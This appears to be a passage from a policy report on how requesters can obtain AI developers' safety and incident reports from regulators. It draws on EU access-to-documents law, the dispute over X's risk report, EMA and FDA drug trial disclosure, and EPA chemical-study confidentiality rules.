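EU citizens have a right of access to Commission documents, as do people who live in a member state and organizations with a registered office in one. The European Commission (2024) requires requesters to give their name, country of residence and postal address. An American reporter living in New York would therefore need a European colleague to make the request, although a European can use both FOIA and the British act.

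The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can take 15 more if the request is complex. It must look for documents that it "holds", and its 2024 rules define a received document as one that the sender intentionally delivered. This definition may matter for model reports because the code requires signatories to give the AI Office "access" to them. If officials read a report on a company's own system and saved nothing, the Commission could say that it held no document. American nuclear inspectors similarly once read industry evaluations without keeping copies.

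The Commission has less excuse for refusing a request when it has saved the file. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, considered three drafts of a law on construction products in *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with two requests*. Officials had found the drafts in internal folders but refused to assess them for release because nobody had entered them in the official register. The Ombudsman called this maladministration. A requester can also challenge a claim that no document exists. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* recounts how The New York Times did so over text messages between the Commission's president and Pfizer's chief executive. The newspaper won in May 2025 because the Commission could not plausibly explain why it had not found the messages. Both correspondents had publicly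 acknowledged them. A developer's public statement that it had reported an incident would be similar evidence that a report exists.

Once officials have the document, they compare it with the exceptions in Article 4 of the regulation:

| Interest that release would harm | Can an overriding public interest defeat the exception? |
|---|---|
| Public security, defense, international relations, personal privacy | No |
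| Commercial interests | Yes |
| Court proceedings and legal advice | Yes |
| Inspections, investigations and audits | Yes |
| The institution's decision-making, if release would seriously undermine it | Yes |

A passage explaining how to defeat a model's safeguards could fall under the public security exception. A requester could not then argue that the public needed to read it, and institutions have wide discretion in judging such harm. The commercial interests exception would most naturally cover a model's design. According to Bollen's *EU General Court* (2026), the EU's General Court accepted commercial interests in 2026 as a reason to withhold technical data on a COVID-19 vaccine. Officials' notes on whether to act against a developer could fall under the decision-making exception, at least until the officials had decided.

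If it is unclear whether an exception applies to a company's document, the Commission must consult the company and give it at least five working days to answer. The company has no veto, and if it doesn't answer, the Commission decides alone. If the Commission plans to release a document over the company's objection, it must wait ten working days so that the company can go to court to block the release, as a company in the United States can with a reverse-FOIA suit. A document released to one requester becomes available to everyone.

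If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC)* (2026), the Commission received 6,434 requests in 2025. It refused access completely for 22.8 percent of the documents requested, gave partial access to 48.7 percent and released 28.5 percent in full. More than half of the exceptions it used were for personal data, so many of the partial releases may have left out little besides names.

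A requester who is refused has 15 working days to file a second, "confirmatory" application, which the Commission's central secretariat handles with the agreement of the Commission's lawyers. A second application is usually worthwhile, because this review widened access in nearly two-thirds of cases in 2025. But the investigations exception made up 8 percent of the exceptions used at the initial stage and 21.5 percent of those used at the confirmatory stage, which suggests that refusals based on it are harder to reverse.

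After a second refusal, the requester can complain to the Ombudsman or sue in the General Court. Complaining to the Ombudsman is free, and the Ombudsman can read the document but cannot order its release. The court can annul a refusal, and the Commission must then make a new decision. A requester has about two months to sue, and a complaint to the Ombudsman does not extend that deadline. Court cases are also slow. *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access* (Eccles and Brzeziński, 2026) reports that the environmental group ClientEarth won a case in March 2026 about pesticide documents that the Commission had refused to release in 2021.

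### The general presumption of confidentiality

The Commission must normally examine each document before refusing to release it. Since a 2010 ruling on State aid, the EU's courts have made exceptions for certain classes of file. For these files, the Commission can apply a general presumption of confidentiality, which means it can assume that releasing anything in the file would cause harm and has no duty to look for parts it could release. The requester can try to show that a particular document falls outside the presumption, or that an overriding public interest requires its release, but must do so without having read the document.

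The courts have accepted a presumption against disclosure for the Commission's files on State aid, mergers and cartels, for disputes with member states over breaches of EU law, and for anti-fraud investigations. According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, the laws governing most of these procedures give outsiders no right to see the file and bind the Commission to professional secrecy. The courts reasoned that those laws would lose much of their effect if anyone could get the same papers under Regulation 1049/2001.

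EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, objects that these presumptions put a large part of the Commission's main activities out of public reach. The presumptions are also hard to reconcile with a regulation that requires institutions to justify each refusal. The courts have set some limits, rejecting a presumption for drug trial reports held by the EU's medicines regulator.

In December 2024 the European Commission added to its rules of procedure a list of files that it presumes are confidential. The list goes beyond the court rulings by including procedures under the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest online platforms, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires them to manage risks to users and society. It also includes "comparable administrative procedures". Privacy International found that no court had recognized a presumption for either act when the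 Commission adopted the list, although an internal briefing note described the list as a codification of existing case law.

The list does not mention the AI Act, but an official could easily describe AI Act proceedings as comparable. Under both the DSA and the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, issue preliminary findings and impose fines, and only the accused company has a right to see the file.

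The General Court has held in other cases that the Commission cannot use its own rules to narrow a regulation that the EU's legislature passed. Two lawsuits now challenge the list. Emilio De Capitani, a former European Parliament official, brought one with academics and civil society groups. ClientEarth brought the other after the Commission rejected its request to reconsider the rules. No judgment appears to have been published in either case by early December 2026.

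Meanwhile, the Commission has applied the presumption. *All material relating to interpretation of the DMA* (2025) records a request for documents on how the Commission interpreted a rule it was enforcing against Meta. The competition department refused access to all of them within four weeks, by analogy with merger, cartel and State aid cases.

The EU General Court had an opportunity to rule on that analogy in February 2026. Edward Batchelor, a lawyer who had represented TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had requested internal documents about the Commission's decision to regulate the company under the Digital Markets Act. *Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber)* (2026) upheld the refusal to release any of the 15 documents, because ByteDance was suing over the decision and release would have exposed the Commission's internal positions to its opponent. The court therefore did not examine the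 investigations exception or the presumption based on it. In May it did accept a presumption in a case brought by the Slovak insurer Novis, but that case concerned an ongoing investigation into an alleged breach of EU law, according to MLex's *Novis Insurance loses appeal against EU Commission over documents access* (2026). Such an investigation is much closer to the categories the courts had already accepted.

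### A journalist's request for X's risk report

The most useful precedent for AI safety reports is a dispute over a risk assessment report from X, formerly Twitter. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess each year how their services might spread illegal content, affect elections or harm children. They send the report to the Commission and must publish it within three months of receiving an outside auditor's report, though they can remove confidential information from the published version.

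X filed its first report on September 14, 2023. Twelve days later, in *X's DSA risk assessment*, Fanta asked the Commission for the report on behalf of the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money. The Commission refused in November, citing X's commercial interests, and he filed a second application the next day. The Commission took more than seven months to answer. By then it had opened a formal investigation of X, partly because of what the report contained, and it cited that investigation as a further reason to refuse. It relied on a general presumption against disclosure and did not assess the report's contents for release.

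Alexander Fanta complained to the Ombudsman in September 2024, when the deadline for suing had probably passed. X published a redacted version of the report that November, on the last day the law allowed and 14 months after the request. Fanta objected that X had blacked out key parts.

The European Commission argued that a risk report becomes part of its case file as soon as it arrives. Only the company under investigation can see that file, and professional secrecy protects what the company has supplied. The Commission added that early release would deprive platforms of their right to redact the reports first. If a platform did not respond when consulted, officials would have to judge for themselves which passages might create security weaknesses. The Commission also warned that platforms would become less willing to cooperate.

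The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, rejected the presumption, mainly because the DSA requires platforms to publish these reports whether or not the Commission is investigating them, so the reports can hardly be entirely secret. She replied to the Commission's point about silent companies that, by the same logic, no document written by an outsider could ever be released. She also doubted that trust would suffer, since platforms are legally required to cooperate and face fines if they don't.

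The Commission's argument about timing is partly persuasive, because the DSA gives a platform months to prepare a public version, while consultation under the access regulation could give it only five working days. But the argument became much weaker once X had published its version. The remaining question was whether X had redacted too much, and the Commission said only that it had not contested the redactions.

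The Commission also maintained that wanting to check a platform's compliance, or to understand the risks of using it, was a private interest rather than a public one. Anjinho disagreed in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026), citing the harm that platforms can do to children and to fundamental rights, and how quickly companies are developing new AI tools. The Batchelor judgment gives her some support, because the court accepted that transparency and good administration are public interests. But the court also held that general appeals to transparency are not enough, and that transparency weighs less in administrative cases than in lawmaking. A requester would do better to point to a particular danger, such as a known failure in a model that hospitals already use, and show how the report would help people avoid it.

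Anjinho recommended in November 2025 that the Commission examine the report individually, including the parts X had redacted. The Commission declined, and on May 7, 2026, she closed the case with a finding of maladministration. By then the request was more than two and a half years old, and Fanta had received nothing from the Commission itself.

### The iBorderCtrl lie detector

A requester had more success in a court case over documents about an AI system, in which the agency did not rely on a general presumption. The EU gave about €4.5 million to iBorderCtrl, a research project that tested an automated lie detector on travelers. An animated border guard questioned volunteers while software looked for signs of deception in their faces. In November 2018 Patrick Breyer, a German politician who later became a member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's Research Executive Agency for documents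 on the project's approval and progress. The agency released some but withheld many others to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved.

In *Breyer v. Research Executive Agency*, the General Court partly annulled that refusal in December 2021. The agency had failed to decide on the documents about the project's approval. It also should not have withheld some of the reports in full, because parts of them, such as general discussion of the legal and ethical questions such a system raises, did not concern the tools and technology the participants had developed. The court let the agency withhold information about the technology itself.

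Breyer also argued that because the technology could affect fundamental rights, the public had an overriding interest in knowing about it while researchers were still developing it. The General Court accepted that the public had an interest, but thought the participants' duty to publicize their results after the project would largely satisfy it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed his appeal in September 2023, nearly five years after the request.

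This ruling helps requesters seek partial release of AI safety reports, because the Commission could often separate a model report's technical detail from its accounts of the company's procedures and reasoning. It is less helpful for arguing that the public interest favors release. If a signatory has published a summary of its model report, the Commission could argue, as in Breyer's case, that the summary meets the public's need. The requester's best answer would be that the company wrote the summary and chose what to leave out. This answer is stronger if the requester can point to a specific omission, such as an outside evaluation that the summary does not mention.

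### How Article 78 and the access regulation fit together

The AI Act and Regulation 1049/2001 have equal rank, and neither expressly overrides the other. The Commission has accepted that the same is true of the DSA. It could still reasonably argue for a presumption against disclosure of AI files, because Article 78 requires confidentiality and the 2026 procedural rules give access only to the accused company and its advisers. The same features persuaded the courts to accept a presumption in merger and cartel cases. The Commission could also argue that developers will write less candidly about a model's dangerous abilities if competitors or criminals may be able to request the report.

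A requester can reply that Article 78 protects much the same interests as the exceptions in the access regulation. Article 78 does not require the Commission to withhold passages that threaten none of those interests, so officials can obey both laws by removing only the passages that would cause harm. The procedural rules support this reading, since they protect documents only "in so far as" they contain secrets.

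The Ombudsman's reasoning about X's report would apply only partly to developers' model reports and incident reports. The DSA requires platforms to publish the report itself, with redactions, while the AI Act does not require developers to publish either kind of report. The code provides for publishing summaries of frameworks and model reports, but only under certain conditions. A developer therefore has stronger grounds than X to expect confidentiality, particularly for an incident report.

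Merger files are perhaps the closest match among the accepted categories, because companies must notify the Commission of a large merger before completing it, much as a developer files a model report by the day of release. But the presumption protects the Commission's work in deciding whether to approve or block the merger. The AI Office makes no such decision on a model report, and may read it and do nothing further. If the presumption covered such a report, it would apply before any investigation had begun, with no obvious point at which it should end.

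A court would therefore probably accept a presumption against disclosure for a file in open proceedings against a developer, but should be more skeptical about a routine filing. In X's case, however, the Commission opened an investigation months after the request and only then cited the investigations exception. An AI developer's report could likewise gain stronger protection while the requester waited for an answer.

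That protection could last a long time because, under the Commission's list, proceedings remain open until nobody can challenge the final decision in court. The AI rules normally give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and court cases can extend it further. Most proceedings should end much sooner, but a report could still stay closed until after people have stopped using the model it describes.

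The argument about cooperation is stronger for the AI code than for the DSA, because companies can leave the code. Companies that left would still have to report serious incidents under the Act, but the AI Office might receive less detailed documents in a less consistent form. The argument is weaker for the code than for the American and British testing institutes, because developers do not have to report to those institutes.

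If the Commission had to examine each document, a framework would be the easiest to obtain, since much of its text may already be public. The Commission should also be able to release the date of an incident and the harm it caused when victims know about the event. It would probably release a model report with heavy redactions to the test results and safeguards. Requesters would gain the most by contesting redactions to the section explaining why the company considered the model safe enough to release, because that section is likely to contain fewer technical secrets than the rest.

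### Requests about the AI Act so far

No request to the Commission for a developer's framework, model report or incident report appears to have become public by early December 2026. The known requests concern how officials wrote the AI Act and the code.

In April 2023 a nongovernmental organization asked the Commission's trade department for its correspondence on the proposed AI Act. The department missed its deadlines and answered that August, after the group had complained to the Ombudsman. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*, the department identified 14 documents. It released three in full and seven with only personal data removed. It withheld two others completely and two in part, because releasing them might have weakened the EU's position in trade talks. In September 2024, 17 months after the request, the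 Commission released more of those four documents during a second inquiry, explaining that the AI Act had passed and some of the talks had ended. The group was satisfied with this response.

In December 2025, a researcher requested records of how outside experts and organizations had helped draft the code. The Commission extended its deadline to January 29, 2026, missed it, and in February asked the researcher to limit the request to 15 documents. The Commission held about 1,000 feedback forms on successive drafts and more than 400 submissions to an earlier consultation. The researcher replied that 15 documents would be too few for meaningful research, but offered to narrow the request to material on safety and security. The Commission later sent three replies with a total of 17 attachments, some of which may have been cover letters. The volume of material was an obstacle to access, even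 though the Commission had not treated the whole subject as confidential.

Someone who wants a developer's safety documents should therefore ask for a few specific items, such as one company's incident reports from a given month. Even a refusal could be informative, because the European Commission requires its departments to give a refused requester at least a list of the documents by category, unless the list would itself cause harm. Batchelor received no documents, but he learned that the Commission had 15 of them, of three kinds. A similar reply from the AI Office could confirm that a company had reported an incident, and the requester would not have to sue for it, as an American requester normally must to get a Vaughn index.

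## Drug trial data at the European and US medicines regulators

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses many of the EU's new medicines, falls under the same access regulation as the Commission's AI Office. Until 2010 it usually refused requests for clinical study reports, the full accounts of drug trials that companies submit when they seek approval. It now publishes many of them online. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds much the same material but generally releases it only on request, sometimes after a lawsuit. In 2025 it began publishing its letters refusing to approve drugs, which it had long treated as confidential.

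### From refusal to publication in Europe

In 2007 Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen, researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen, asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for trial reports and protocols on two weight-loss drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. The agency refused, citing the manufacturers' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who inspected the documents, found no commercial secrets in them and pressed for their release. In 2010 EMA agreed to release the documents and adopted a policy of releasing trial reports on request.

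EMA then began publishing reports without waiting for a request. Its *Clinical data publication* explains that the policy covers new applications submitted from January 2015, whether or not the agency approves the drug. Anyone who opens an account and accepts the terms of use can read the company's overview and summary of its evidence, the individual study reports, and appendices that include each trial's protocol and statistical methods.

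Companies propose the redactions. They must anonymize patients and justify each passage they want to withhold as commercially confidential. EMA's starting position is that clinical data generally is not commercially confidential. In the published version, a black box with a red label marks each commercial redaction, so readers can see how much a company has withheld for that reason. In the first year, EMA published 54 files on 50 medicines.

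The European Medicines Agency then stopped publishing trial data for most medicines for about five years. It suspended publication in December 2018, when it was operating under business continuity plans and preparing to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit (EMA, 2023). It made an exception for COVID-19 products from 2020, and published 206,771 pages on them in 2022. It resumed publication for drugs with new active substances that its expert committee assessed from September 2023 onward, and released the first of those files in January 2024.

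Quigley's *Clinical data publication* (2024) sets out a plan to extend publication to major new uses of existing drugs and to nearly all new applications, except those for generics and similar copies. Instem's *Navigating the New EMA Policy 0070 Step 2*, a software vendor's guide, reports that this step began in May 2025. For the large backlog of older files, Quigley proposed that EMA publish each one only after someone requests it, which would make it available to everyone, not just the requester.

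### PTC and MSD at the Court of Justice

Two companies sued to stop EMA from releasing reports. PTC Therapeutics sued over a clinical study report on its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. According to cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*, another drug company, whose name is not public, had requested the report. MSD Animal Health sued over toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. EMA had decided in November 2015 to release both sets of reports with some redactions. The companies lost in the General Court in 2018 and in the Court of Justice in January 2020.

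The companies' broadest claim was that a general presumption of confidentiality covered the entire reports. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), an institution may rely on such a presumption but doesn't have to, and it can always examine the documents individually instead. EMA had examined the reports individually and redacted some passages, so the companies could not insist on the presumption.

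This helps a regulator that wants to release documents more than it helps a requester who has been refused them. If the AI Office examined a developer's model report and decided to release most of it, the developer could not demand that the office treat the whole report as confidential. But if the AI Office itself invoked a presumption of confidentiality, the requester would still have to persuade a court that no such presumption should exist for that kind of file.

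The companies also argued that competitors could misuse the data. The judges would not accept a general risk of misuse. A company that wants to keep a passage secret must now:

- identify the passage precisely;
- explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data in it;
- show how release would specifically, and foreseeably, damage its commercial interests;
- do all this before the agency makes its decision.

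The deadline mattered in these cases because courts judge a release decision on the information the agency had at the time. Witness statements that the companies produced afterward therefore could not help them. PTC had not told EMA which passages would harm it if released, and MSD had not identified any even in the General Court proceedings.

Third, the companies argued that release during the data exclusivity period would undermine EMA's later decisions on generic drugs. In this period, which follows a drug's approval, makers of generics cannot rely on the original company's trial data to get their own products approved. The court answered that decisions on generics would be separate, and that EMA had already finished deciding on the original drugs when the requests arrived.

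EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, responded that the industry supports disclosing trial results and sharing data "responsibly", a position that still lets companies contest the release of particular passages. EMA welcomed the judgments as confirmation that exceptions to transparency must be narrow. It had defended its decisions for more than four years, whereas California's motor vehicle department didn't oppose Waymo's request for an injunction, and Waymo's redactions stayed in place.

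### What counts as a trade secret at the FDA

American requesters won an important definition of "trade secret" in 1983 but got few documents as a result. In 1979 the Public Citizen Health Research Group, a consumer organization, had asked the FDA for safety data on artificial lenses that surgeons implant after removing cataracts. The records included several thousand reports of adverse reactions. The FDA withheld the records as trade secrets, which its regulations defined as almost any information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who lack it.

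In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration* (1983), the D.C. Circuit rejected that definition. It held that, for FOIA purposes, a trade secret is a "secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that a company uses to make its goods and that results from innovation or substantial effort. The judges noticed that the FDA's definition made the rest of Exemption 4 redundant. When they asked the government's lawyer for an example of commercial information that was not also a trade secret, he couldn't give one.

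Under the narrower definition, a report on how patients reacted to a lens is not a trade secret, because it does not describe how to make the lens. It can still be confidential commercial information, and the D.C. Circuit let the FDA withhold most of the records on that basis. The manufacturers had met the harm test then in force by showing that rivals would benefit from their expensive research. The court sent seven documents back to the trial judge to reconsider.

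The court also quoted with approval the view that competitive harm means harm from a rival's use of the information, and does not include embarrassing publicity. It noted that Congress required the FDA to publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness information behind major decisions on medical devices, because the data behind some of the agency's decisions would be secret. An AI agency could write such a summary itself, which would be more reliable than letting the developer choose what to include.

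### Seife and foreseeable harm

In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, over the unanimous objections of its reviewers, who thought the clinical studies were deficient. The two main studies involved the same 12 patients. The head of the FDA's drug center overruled the reviewers, and the commissioner backed her.

Charles Seife, a science writer and journalism professor, requested the file that December and sued the following May. By the end of 2017 the FDA had given him about 45,000 pages. The remaining dispute was over redactions, including some in the two study reports. Sarepta, the drug's manufacturer, joined the case to defend the redactions.

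Trial courts had disagreed about whether the foreseeable-harm rule, under Exemption 4, means harm to secrecy itself or harm to the company's business. The Second Circuit issued the first appeals ruling on the question in *Seife v. FDA* (2022). It required foreseeable harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, but did not require the agency to put a dollar value on that harm.

Seife still lost. Sarepta's chief of staff had described how competitors could use the redacted passages to design studies of similar drugs, run trials comparing their products with Exondys 51, or guess what Sarepta would measure next. Seife's own expert conceded that some of the material had "small incremental value to competitors". The court found this concession sufficient because the expert disputed only how much harm release would cause. The court called the dispute inside the FDA concerning, but FOIA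 has no exception for releases that would serve public health.

PTC and Sarepta both tried to keep similar reports on drugs for the same disease confidential. Unlike PTC, Sarepta explained in detail how disclosure would harm it, and it might well have kept some passages secret in Europe too. The regulators also took opposite sides, with EMA arguing for release and the FDA for redaction, and each won its case.

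### The Pfizer vaccine file

The FDA approved Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine on August 23, 2021. Four days later, a group of scientists and doctors called Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency requested everything in the approval file. The group sued in federal court in Texas in September. The FDA said that a small office had to check every page for trade secrets and personal details, and offered to process 500 pages a month. It did not claim that it could withhold the whole file.

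The file ran to roughly 450,000 pages, so releasing all of it would have taken about 75 years. The requesters asked for everything within 108 days, the time they said the FDA had taken to review the application. On January 6, 2022, Judge Mark Pittman ordered the agency to produce 55,000 pages a month. He later let the agency start more slowly and then catch up.

| Release | Approximate pages a month | Time to release 450,000 pages at that pace |
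|---|---|---|
| FDA's offer for the Pfizer file | 500 | 75 years |
| FDA's production to Seife in 2017 | 10,000 | Just under 4 years |
| EMA's COVID-19 publications in 2022 | 17,000 | A little over 2 years |
| Judge Pittman's order | 55,000 | 8 months |

The FDA processed pages for Seife about 20 times faster than it offered to process the Pfizer file, though it had other requests to answer and Seife's pages may have been easier to check. At EMA, companies prepare the redacted copies and officials review them, which probably explains part of EMA's figure. An AI regulator that had to redact long technical reports without such help could offer a schedule similar to the FDA's for the Pfizer file, even if it had no objection to release.

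### The FDA's refusal letters

When the FDA decides it cannot approve a drug application as submitted, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA traditionally published such a letter only if it later approved the drug. If a company gave up on a drug, the public might never see the letter.

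Companies could describe the letters as they liked. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* cites a 2015 study in which FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned 93 of the letters' 687 reasons for refusing approval, or about 14 percent. Outsiders could not have done the study then because they did not have the letters. An FDA task force had proposed publishing them in 2010, but the agency had not acted. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, supported the idea but said he dropped it because redacting the letters would take too many people.

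The FDA changed course in July 2025 and published 200 complete response letters. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, found that all the letters concerned drugs the agency had since approved and that most were already public. But in September the agency released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications, with the companies' names, and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. It would still remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details.

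That promise lasted about seven months. In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling, acting for a drug company it did not name, petitioned the FDA to stop the releases. The firm argued that publication "contravenes decades of agency practice with no adequate explanation", according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). It also asked for companies to get notice before publication so that they could contest redactions. The FDA paused the releases that month, but the health department did not confirm this until July, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*.

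On July 10, days after the confirmation, the agency posted 14 more letters, Fierce Biotech reported. Most of them cited manufacturing problems, and some had whole sections blacked out, according to PharmaVoice. IntuitionLabs counted 458 letters in the public database by mid-August (*FDA Complete Response Letter Database*, 2026). In November, the agency appeared to have paused disclosures again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

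Eva Temkin, an industry lawyer, argues in RAPS's *Expert* that the FDA violates its own regulations by publishing letters about unapproved drugs. Those regulations presume that even the existence of an unapproved application can be confidential. IntuitionLabs describes a planned rule that would end this presumption, but until the FDA adopts such a rule, a company could sue to block publication and would have a reasonable argument. Marty Makary, the commissioner who promoted the policy, has also left the agency. AI officials who want to publish their own findings would be safer adopting a formal rule first.

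### What researchers found in the documents

The 2007 request for the weight-loss drug reports eventually let researchers measure how much journal articles leave out. Jeppe Schroll, Elisabeth Penninga and Gøtzsche obtained the clinical study reports for seven placebo-controlled trials of orlistat from EMA and compared them with the protocols and published papers. In *PLOS Medicine* in 2016, they reported that the papers had included between 3 and 33 percent of the adverse events recorded in the study reports. The papers used filters, such as counting only common events, that readers could not see. Some filtering is normal in a short article, but a doctor who read only the article would have underestimated how often patients had side effects.

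A better-known case involved the flu drug Tamiflu, which governments had stockpiled partly because they believed it kept people out of hospital. A widely cited analysis supporting this belief pooled ten trials, most of them unpublished. A team from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, spent years trying to get the full trial reports. EMA supplied parts of them under its new policy, and the manufacturer eventually provided the rest. The team's 2014 review found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours but did not reduce hospital admissions, and that it caused nausea and vomiting.

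The dispute continued after the Cochrane review. A 2015 analysis of individual patients' data found fewer hospital admissions among people with confirmed influenza who took the drug, though a foundation with money from the manufacturer had paid for the analysis. The two sides could at least use the underlying data to argue about which patients to count, which neither could have done from the published articles alone.

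Research using the FDA's refusal letters has been simpler so far. IntuitionLabs reports that an outside project coded 284 letters from the first release and found concerns about manufacturing facilities in 58 percent and clinical concerns in 28 percent. The clinical figure probably understates how often drugs fail for clinical reasons, because the release covered only drugs that the FDA later approved, and manufacturing problems are usually easier to fix than a drug that doesn't work.

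### Which of these conditions AI reports share

Drug regulators make a formal decision on each product. In PTC's case, that allowed the court to say that EMA had finished deliberating, and in Seife's it gave an outsider a specific decision to question. AI developers in Europe, California and New York file reports but do not wait for approval. The nearest equivalent to a drug decision is the day a model goes on sale, by which the EU code requires signatories to have given the AI Office a model report. A regulator could start a disclosure timetable from that date, but outsiders would have no official judgment on the model to check against the evidence.

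AI reports are more like drug files in having a standard format. Drug companies follow an international template in their applications, so EMA can specify in advance which parts it will publish. The EU code prescribes topics for a model report, and California's incident form has fixed fields. But the tests behind these documents differ between developers, which makes it harder to set general rules about which results are commercially sensitive. It would also be harder to make the kind of comparison that Schroll and his colleagues did.

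So far no AI regulator has shown that it is as willing as EMA to go to court to defend the release of documents. The Commission fought to withhold X's risk report, the White House has withheld its review framework, and officials reportedly told the American testing center to stop publishing on American models. The British institute publishes some results, but it can test only with developers' consent. EMA is in a stronger position because companies need its approval to sell their drugs, so they can't respond to disclosure by refusing to deal with the agency.

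Patents and data exclusivity limit what a drug company's rivals can do with a published trial report. AI developers lack these protections, so a competitor could copy a training or safety technique as soon as it read about it. Some AI test results would also help attackers, which is seldom true of drug trial results. Developers therefore have better grounds than drug companies for redacting technical passages, but not for withholding how often a safeguard failed if that number reveals nothing about the method.

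EMA's timetable might be the easiest part of its system to apply to AI. Under the schedule that Quigley presented, a company submits its proposed redactions within 30 days of the expert committee's opinion, and the agency publishes the file within 120 days. If the AI Office asked for a redacted copy on a similar schedule after a model's release, developers would have more time to object than the five working days that the access regulation guarantees them. The public could read the report while the model was still in use. Seife waited more than five and a half years for a final answer, and most AI models would be obsolete by then.

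## Chemical and pesticide studies: laws that limit secrecy for safety data

The FDA started publishing its refusal letters and then paused, which an agency can do when openness is only its own policy. For chemicals, pesticides and food, US and EU statutes require openness, so a company generally can't keep a study of its product's hazards secret. California and New York, by contrast, made AI incident reports exempt from disclosure.

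### Health and safety studies under the Toxic Substances Control Act

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates industrial chemicals in the United States under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA). Congress rewrote section 14, the act's confidentiality section, in 2016. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2613*, which contains the current text, forbids EPA to release information covered by FOIA's Exemption 4 if the company has properly claimed confidentiality, but excludes health and safety studies from that protection. EPA can't use Exemption 4 to refuse a request for a study of a chemical if the chemical is on sale, or if the law requires companies to test it or to notify EPA about it in advance.

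A company can keep secret the proportions of a mixture and how it makes a chemical, even when those details appear in a study. A reader could therefore learn what dose of a solvent damaged rats' livers, but not how the company makes the solvent.

Congress defined a health and safety study as any study of any effect of a chemical on health or the environment, including the "underlying information". The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, argued that this definition covered the whole report. Judge Harry Edwards disagreed, writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). He wrote that a study is the evaluation of a chemical's effects and the data behind it, so a company can redact its name, its marketing plans and the name of a laboratory it owns.

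The group objected that readers need such details to judge how reliable a study is. Edwards answered that a detail can be useful without being part of an evaluation of, for example, the death rate of water fleas. That is a fair reading of the definition, but it may keep readers from learning that a company tested its own product. Legislators writing an AI law could avoid this by requiring the evaluator's identity to be public.

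### Claims that companies must justify

For other information, a company must claim confidentiality when it submits the document. It must state that it has protected the information, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that competitors could not easily discover the information by reverse engineering, and that release would probably cause "substantial harm" to its competitive position. The last requirement resembles the 1974 test that the Supreme Court rejected for FOIA in 2019. Congress added this requirement to the chemicals law in 2016, and it still applies.

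Companies don't routinely have to justify confidentiality claims for manufacturing processes, sales information, customers and suppliers, the full composition of mixtures, specific uses, production volumes, or the identity of a chemical not yet on the market. If someone requests such information under FOIA, however, EPA must ask the company for whatever justification it needs to decide whether an exemption applies.

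The act also provides for emergencies. EPA must disclose even a valid secret, without weighing the cost to the company, if disclosure is necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. Doctors, nurses and poison control staff can obtain secret information to treat a patient, usually after signing a confidentiality agreement. An AI law could give similar access to a hospital whose computers a model had attacked.

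EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* reports the outcomes of confidential business information (CBI) claims. The table compares its figures through April 1, 2025, with EPA figures archived in January 2021.

| Result of completed reviews | Archived January 2021 | To April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewed claims approved | 882 (56%) | 6,483 (61%) |
| All reviewed claims denied | 602 (38%) | 3,042 (28%) |
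| Some approved, some denied | 97 (6%) | 1,168 (11%) |
| Total | 1,581 | 10,693 |

EPA changed how it counts cases in August 2021, so the two columns are only roughly comparable. In both columns, EPA rejected at least part of what companies claimed as confidential in about four out of ten cases. Some of those companies may have had real secrets but failed to do the paperwork. Even so, the figures are a good reason to check an AI developer's claim that a safety report is confidential.

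EPA must review nearly all confidentiality claims for a chemical's identity, but it reviews other claims that need justification only in every fourth submission. It is supposed to decide within 90 days, and if it misses the deadline, the claim stands. EPA lists 17,364 cases as still under review, but its own totals imply no more than about 7,500, so the size of the backlog is unclear.

### The first claims expire

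Most confidentiality claims that need justification expire after ten years unless the company renews them. The first reached that limit in June 2026. *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*, an update from the law firm Steptoe, says EPA expects expirations to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027. Claims in categories that need no routine justification, such as processes and customers, don't expire.

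EPA must warn a company at least 60 days before a confidentiality claim expires. The company then has until 30 days before expiry to justify an extension, which can last another ten years. The act sets no limit on the number of extensions. According to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claims Expiration Webinar* (2026), the agency must review every extension request, and a claim lapses without further notice if the company doesn't submit one. But if EPA is late in sending a warning or deciding on a request, it keeps the information secret until it has done so.

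Companies can't restart the confidentiality period for a chemical's identity by filing another claim. Under EPA's Federal Register notice, the period ends ten years after the first approved claim. An AI law would need the same rule because developers describe the same safeguards in multiple reports.

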